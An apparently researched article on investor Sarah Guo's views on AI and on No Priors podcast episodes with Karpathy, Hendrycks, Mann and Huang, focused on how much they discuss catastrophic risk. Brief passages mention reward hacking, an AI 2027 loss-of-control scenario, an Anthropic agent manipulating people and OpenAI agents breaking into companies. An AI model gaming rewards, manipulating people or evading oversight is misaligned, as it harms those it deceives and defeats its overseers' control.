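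Srivastava told Guo and Gil that people could argue over whether DeepSeek's model was at the absolute frontier, but that it matched the frontier of three months earlier. He sells the means to run such models, so he has a reason to understate the gap. The AI Corner also describes open-weight models from China and Europe as close to the frontier. According to Dotan, American labs have lost ground to Chinese labs in open models since DeepSeek's breakout in 2025.

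A three-month gap helps Guo's economic argument a good deal, because a company that can wait that long for the same quality doesn't have to pay a lab's prices, and the lab has little time to earn back the cost of each advance. But Srivastava said that his customers look for capability first and cut costs later, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that many buyers will pay extra for the newest model.

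The same short gap makes the safety objection more urgent. If the gap is three months and a closed model gains the ability to break into a certain kind of system in January, anyone could download a model with that ability by April. Defenders with access to the closed model would have only those three months to repair what they could. Restricting only American releases would do little about this, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models and could keep publishing them. Users who wanted open weights could still use the Chinese models after losing access to the American ones. A restriction would help more if China adopted it too, or if it covered a dangerous ability that no open-weight model had yet reached.

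## What do Guo and the guests on No Priors say about AI progress and catastrophic risk?

Guo has often spoken publicly about how fast AI is improving, but has said very little about how it might cause a catastrophe. The fullest record of Guo's own views is a March 2026 No Priors conversation with the researcher Andrej Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. Guo described a team working with Conviction whose engineers no longer write code by hand and instead wear microphones and whisper to their AI agents all day. "I thought they were crazy, and now I fully accept it," Guo said.

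### Fast models, slow customers

Guo was already optimistic a year earlier. On April 2, 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Guo said that AI's capabilities were still underhyped, though most AI companies were getting the wrong kind of hype. One example was health care, which Guo had avoided for a decade because it was slow to buy software, but where companies such as Abridge were now selling quickly. Those sales are good evidence that the products had become worth buying, but weaker evidence of how much the models will improve.

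By December 17, 2025, Guo thought that models had proved themselves in enough fields to support a wave of new applications. TBPN Digest's *Sarah Guo on neo labs, AI trading, storytelling* (2025) reports that Guo expected talk of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, and dismissed it in advance as noise. Guo also predicted that someone would make hundreds of millions of dollars from AI-driven trading in 2026. But Guo expected businesses to keep paying people to install AI for them through at least 2027, because reorganizing a company takes a long time.

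Guo was less sure about jobs. In the March 2026 conversation, she noted that demand for software engineers was still rising but couldn't tell whether that would last. She said she was "very thankful" to have a job that involves meeting people.

### The dangers Guo has named

Guo's 2024 interview on Invest Like the Best ran for more than an hour and included an 87-second chapter called "Concerns and Ethical Considerations". On 20VC, another podcast about venture capital, Guo predicted that teams of ten or twenty people would build enormously valuable companies, then raised wealth inequality as a concern. A summary of that interview also lists "the productive and aligned use of AI" among Conviction's aims, but doesn't define "aligned". AI researchers use the word for systems that do what people intend, while investors use it loosely.

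Guo discussed concentration of power with Karpathy, who is wary of a world in which only a few companies control the best models. When he said that centralization had a poor track record, Guo agreed that there were "a lot of pretty bad precedents". Guo then described the balance between closed and open models as healthy and wanted it to last. Guo said that pushing the frontier would stay very expensive, adding, "I want to root for labs that are doing that". Open models, in Guo's account, spread what the labs had already achieved.

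None of these remarks concerns mass casualties or loss of human control. Guo has not, in any known statement, rejected catastrophic risk, called it remote, given it a probability or argued that it is a bad reason to regulate. Guo roots for the frontier labs, so probably does not expect a catastrophe within a few years, but might still put the chance at a few percent, as many people who work at those labs do. Guo was aware of the subject by 2022, when the post announcing Conviction listed safety and national security as matters for public policy.

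### Karpathy on cars, robots and small models

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022 and worked at OpenAI twice, appeared on the No Priors episode *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy* on September 5, 2024. He and the hosts spent the first six minutes on self-driving, including four comparing Tesla's approach with Waymo's. They spent almost ten more on robots, including how Tesla used its automotive models to train Optimus, its humanoid robot. They then discussed the bottlenecks of AI progress, the similarities between AI models and human thinking, the prospect of merging the two, and small models. The last 13 minutes were about education, the business of Karpathy's new company, Eureka Labs.

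No chapter was about safety. The show notes list the subjects but not Karpathy's arguments, though he returned to most of them over the next 18 months and changed his mind about some.

Self-driving matters to forecasts of AI because it is the best-documented case of a technology that impressed people in demonstrations long before it worked reliably. In June 2025 Karpathy warned an audience not to think that self-driving was solved. He said that Waymo's cars look driverless but still rely on a lot of people behind the scenes (Electrek, 2025). Waymo confirms that its staff send instructions to cars that get stuck, but doesn't say how often. Karpathy was sure that self-driving would succeed, but said "it just took a long time". He expected AI agents to take a long time too, and spoke of a decade of agents rather than a year.

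That October, Karpathy was still cautious. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He expected the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to blend into the 2% annual growth that economies have seen for two and a half centuries.

Two months later, in December, Karpathy went from writing most of his code himself to delegating nearly all of it to agents. He told Guo in March 2026 that "something flipped." The forecast of a decade could still be right, since the change could well begin with programming, but the comparison with cars doesn't fit programming well. A self-driving car that makes one bad mistake in a thousand trips is unacceptable, whereas a programmer can run tests on an agent's code, throw away the failures and try again.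 Karpathy's lesson from Tesla applies better to agents that move money or treat patients, because their mistakes are harder to undo.

Karpathy remained cautious about robots. Guo pointed to recent progress and investment in robotics and asked whether the field was finally going to take off. Karpathy replied that most of the self-driving startups of ten years earlier had not made it, and that atoms were "a million times harder" than bits. He expected the physical world to become the larger market, but later. Guo had a stake in the question because Conviction has invested in Sunday Robotics, which makes home robots.

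Guo asked Karpathy whether the labs should break up their single all-purpose models into specialized ones, a question she called "blasphemous". Karpathy liked the idea and compared it to the variety of brains in the animal kingdom, but said he had seen little of it so far. One obstacle, he said, was that nobody yet knew how to fine-tune a model reliably without losing some of its other abilities. Guo suggested that a shortage of computing might force companies to specialize anyway. Baseten, one of Conviction's largest holdings, makes its money running customized models, so Karpathy's answer was only partly encouraging for Guo.

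His views on education changed most. In 2024 he was building a company around AI-assisted teaching. By 2026 he saw little point in writing even a short guide to a 200-line program of his, because anyone could ask an agent to explain it as many times as they needed. He had also asked an agent to write the program, but it couldn't produce anything as simple as his version.

### An experiment that ran overnight

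Much of the March 2026 interview was about AutoResearch, Karpathy's attempt to take himself out of his own research. He gives an agent a goal, a score to improve and a list of what it may change. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, tests the result and tries again. Karpathy, who had two decades of experience, had tuned this model by hand and thought he had done it well. Overnight, the agent found several settings he had missed.

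It was a single small model with an easily measured score. But Karpathy pointed out that the frontier labs have tens of thousands of chips to do the same thing with, and test ideas on small models before scaling them up. He said the labs were all trying to build systems that improve themselves.

Karpathy also said that the method works only where a computer can check the result, and that pushing today's agents too far makes them useless on balance. He compared talking to one to talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once. Models that can program for hours, he said, still tell the same joke they told years ago, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. Guo asked whether this meant that skill at coding wasn't carrying over to other abilities, and Karpathy thought it carried over very little. Guo objected that people can also be good at mathematics and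 bad at jokes. Karpathy agreed but said the labs' story was that every ability would improve automatically, and that this wasn't happening.

Self-improvement is central to many arguments about catastrophic risk. If each model designs the next, people may understand less and less of what they are running, and may notice a fault only after later models have inherited it. Guo instead asked when a model would write better instructions for the research agent than Karpathy could. Guo then proposed a contest in which people would write competing instructions, and a model would learn from the results to write better ones. Guo said "there's no way we don't" get an improvement. Neither Guo nor Karpathy asked how anyone would check the ways such a system was changing.

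Guo had another chance to discuss risk when Karpathy brought up *Daemon*, a novel in which a machine uses people as its sensors and hands. He thought society would reshape itself to serve that machine. Guo returned to the problem of missing training data, though Karpathy hadn't presented his idea as a warning.

He was more careful at home. His household agent ran the lights, heating and security system. It had found his speakers by scanning the network and logged in to them, since they had no password. But he would not give it access to his email or calendar, mainly because of security and privacy concerns.

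Karpathy also explained why he was not working at a frontier lab. He said that employees have a large financial interest in the technology and that there are things they can't say. But he worried that an outsider's judgment would drift, and thought that moving in and out of the labs might be best. Guo joked that Karpathy was looking for a job. He joined Anthropic in May, which fits what he had said. His reasoning also suggests some caution about what he says as an employee, including his comments on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the programmer and blogger Willison reprinted on June 9.

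### Hendrycks, Mann and Huang

Guo interviewed Dan Hendrycks without Gil for the No Priors episode *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying affiliate sponsored SB 1047, and he also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Newsom had vetoed the bill five months before the interview, and the episode's chapter list doesn't mention it.

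Hendrycks had just published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the paper argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, is unavoidably a matter of national security. Its best-known proposal is "mutual assured AI malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence. If one country races to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centers. Since every government knows this, none should start the race.

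The plan works only if governments can see a dangerous project in time and can disable it without starting a war. A giant data center is easy to find, but Karpathy told Guo a year later that volunteers' computers, linked over the internet, might one day "run circles around" the frontier labs at improving models. If that happened, a rival government would have no obvious target to disable.

Guo and Hendrycks discussed deterrence for about five minutes and how people might turn AI into a weapon for nearly as long. They spent less than three and a half minutes in total on safety work inside the labs and the difference between safety and alignment. A much longer interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, had a chapter on open-source AI and safety. Guo's interview had no such chapter, although few interviewers had more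 reason to ask about the subject.

Events have since supported the concern about weapons, at least for hacking. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and that in July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. The writers campaign against superintelligence, but OpenAI has published its own account of the break-ins. The incidents are little evidence of whether governments would deter one another.

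Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared in the June 2025 No Priors episode *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* The show notes link to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. Guo and Gil spent about eight of the episode's 41 minutes on safety, alignment and Anthropic's policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. They also discussed reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

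The notes don't give Mann's answer to the question in the title. A month later, in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he gave even odds of "some kind of super intelligence" by about 2028. Karpathy said that autumn that AGI was a decade away. Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI, so their disagreement was larger than the gap between the dates. Guo has not publicly sided with either. It is too early to check Mann's forecast, but one part of the episode has already aged badly. According to its description, Anthropic was racing to solve safety before releasing agents that control computers. Agents are now in wide use, and Yudkowsky and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an Anthropic agent manipulated people.

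Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, came on the show on January 8, 2026. The episode's title had him "refuting" the idea of an AI bubble, which is a worry about investors losing money rather than people getting hurt. Nvidia sells the chips that a bubble would pay for, so the title gave a lot of credit to someone with a financial interest in the question. The boom has continued so far. The best evidence for Huang's view is customer spending, as in Anthropic's rising revenue, because heavy investment would also occur in a bubble.

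### *No Priors* as a forum

The trailer for No Priors includes the question of whether in ten years people will be "forced to please our AGI overlords". Few episodes address it. Among the 100 No Priors episodes listed from June 27, 2024, to July 9, 2026, no title names an organization devoted to AI safety, although one guest, Hendrycks, directs one. Three titles contain "superintelligence": those of the episodes with Hendrycks, with Mann, and with Jacob Helberg on the American economy. "Safety" appears once, in the title of an episode about Waymo's cars, and "risk" appears once, in the phrase "at-risk businesses".

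Titles are a crude measure of what an episode covers, and they don't reflect the eight minutes with Mann. The list also starts too late to include many early episodes, among them Arthur Mensch's discussion of bioweapons in 2023. The show's feed had 176 items by August 2026. But the seven episodes in which Guo and Gil talked without a guest, not counting compilations, have titles about markets, models, robots and stock listings. The last of these, the 40-minute forecast for 2026, was titled "Foundation Models, IPOs, and Robotics".

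The other guest choices suggest the same. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, each came on once in those two years, as did Hendrycks, who supported the bill. Huang came on twice, for almost two hours in total, while Hendrycks got 36 minutes. But the hosts included Hendrycks's interview among nine favorite conversations in No Priors' *The Best of 2025 (So Far) with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil* (2025), so they did not treat him as a token guest.

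Show notes make it difficult to judge how hard the hosts press their guests. In the March 2026 transcript, Guo follows technical points closely and is willing to disagree about what AI can do, as with the bad jokes. When Karpathy described researchers automating themselves out of work, Guo sympathized with them and moved on to why Karpathy wasn't at a lab himself.

Guo and Karpathy also knew each other well from his time working in Conviction's office. On air, Guo recalled walking into "the office" and finding him absorbed in his agents, and asked whether he had seen a text message about the contest. Her introduction didn't explain the arrangement, so listeners could have guessed that they were friends without knowing they had shared an office.
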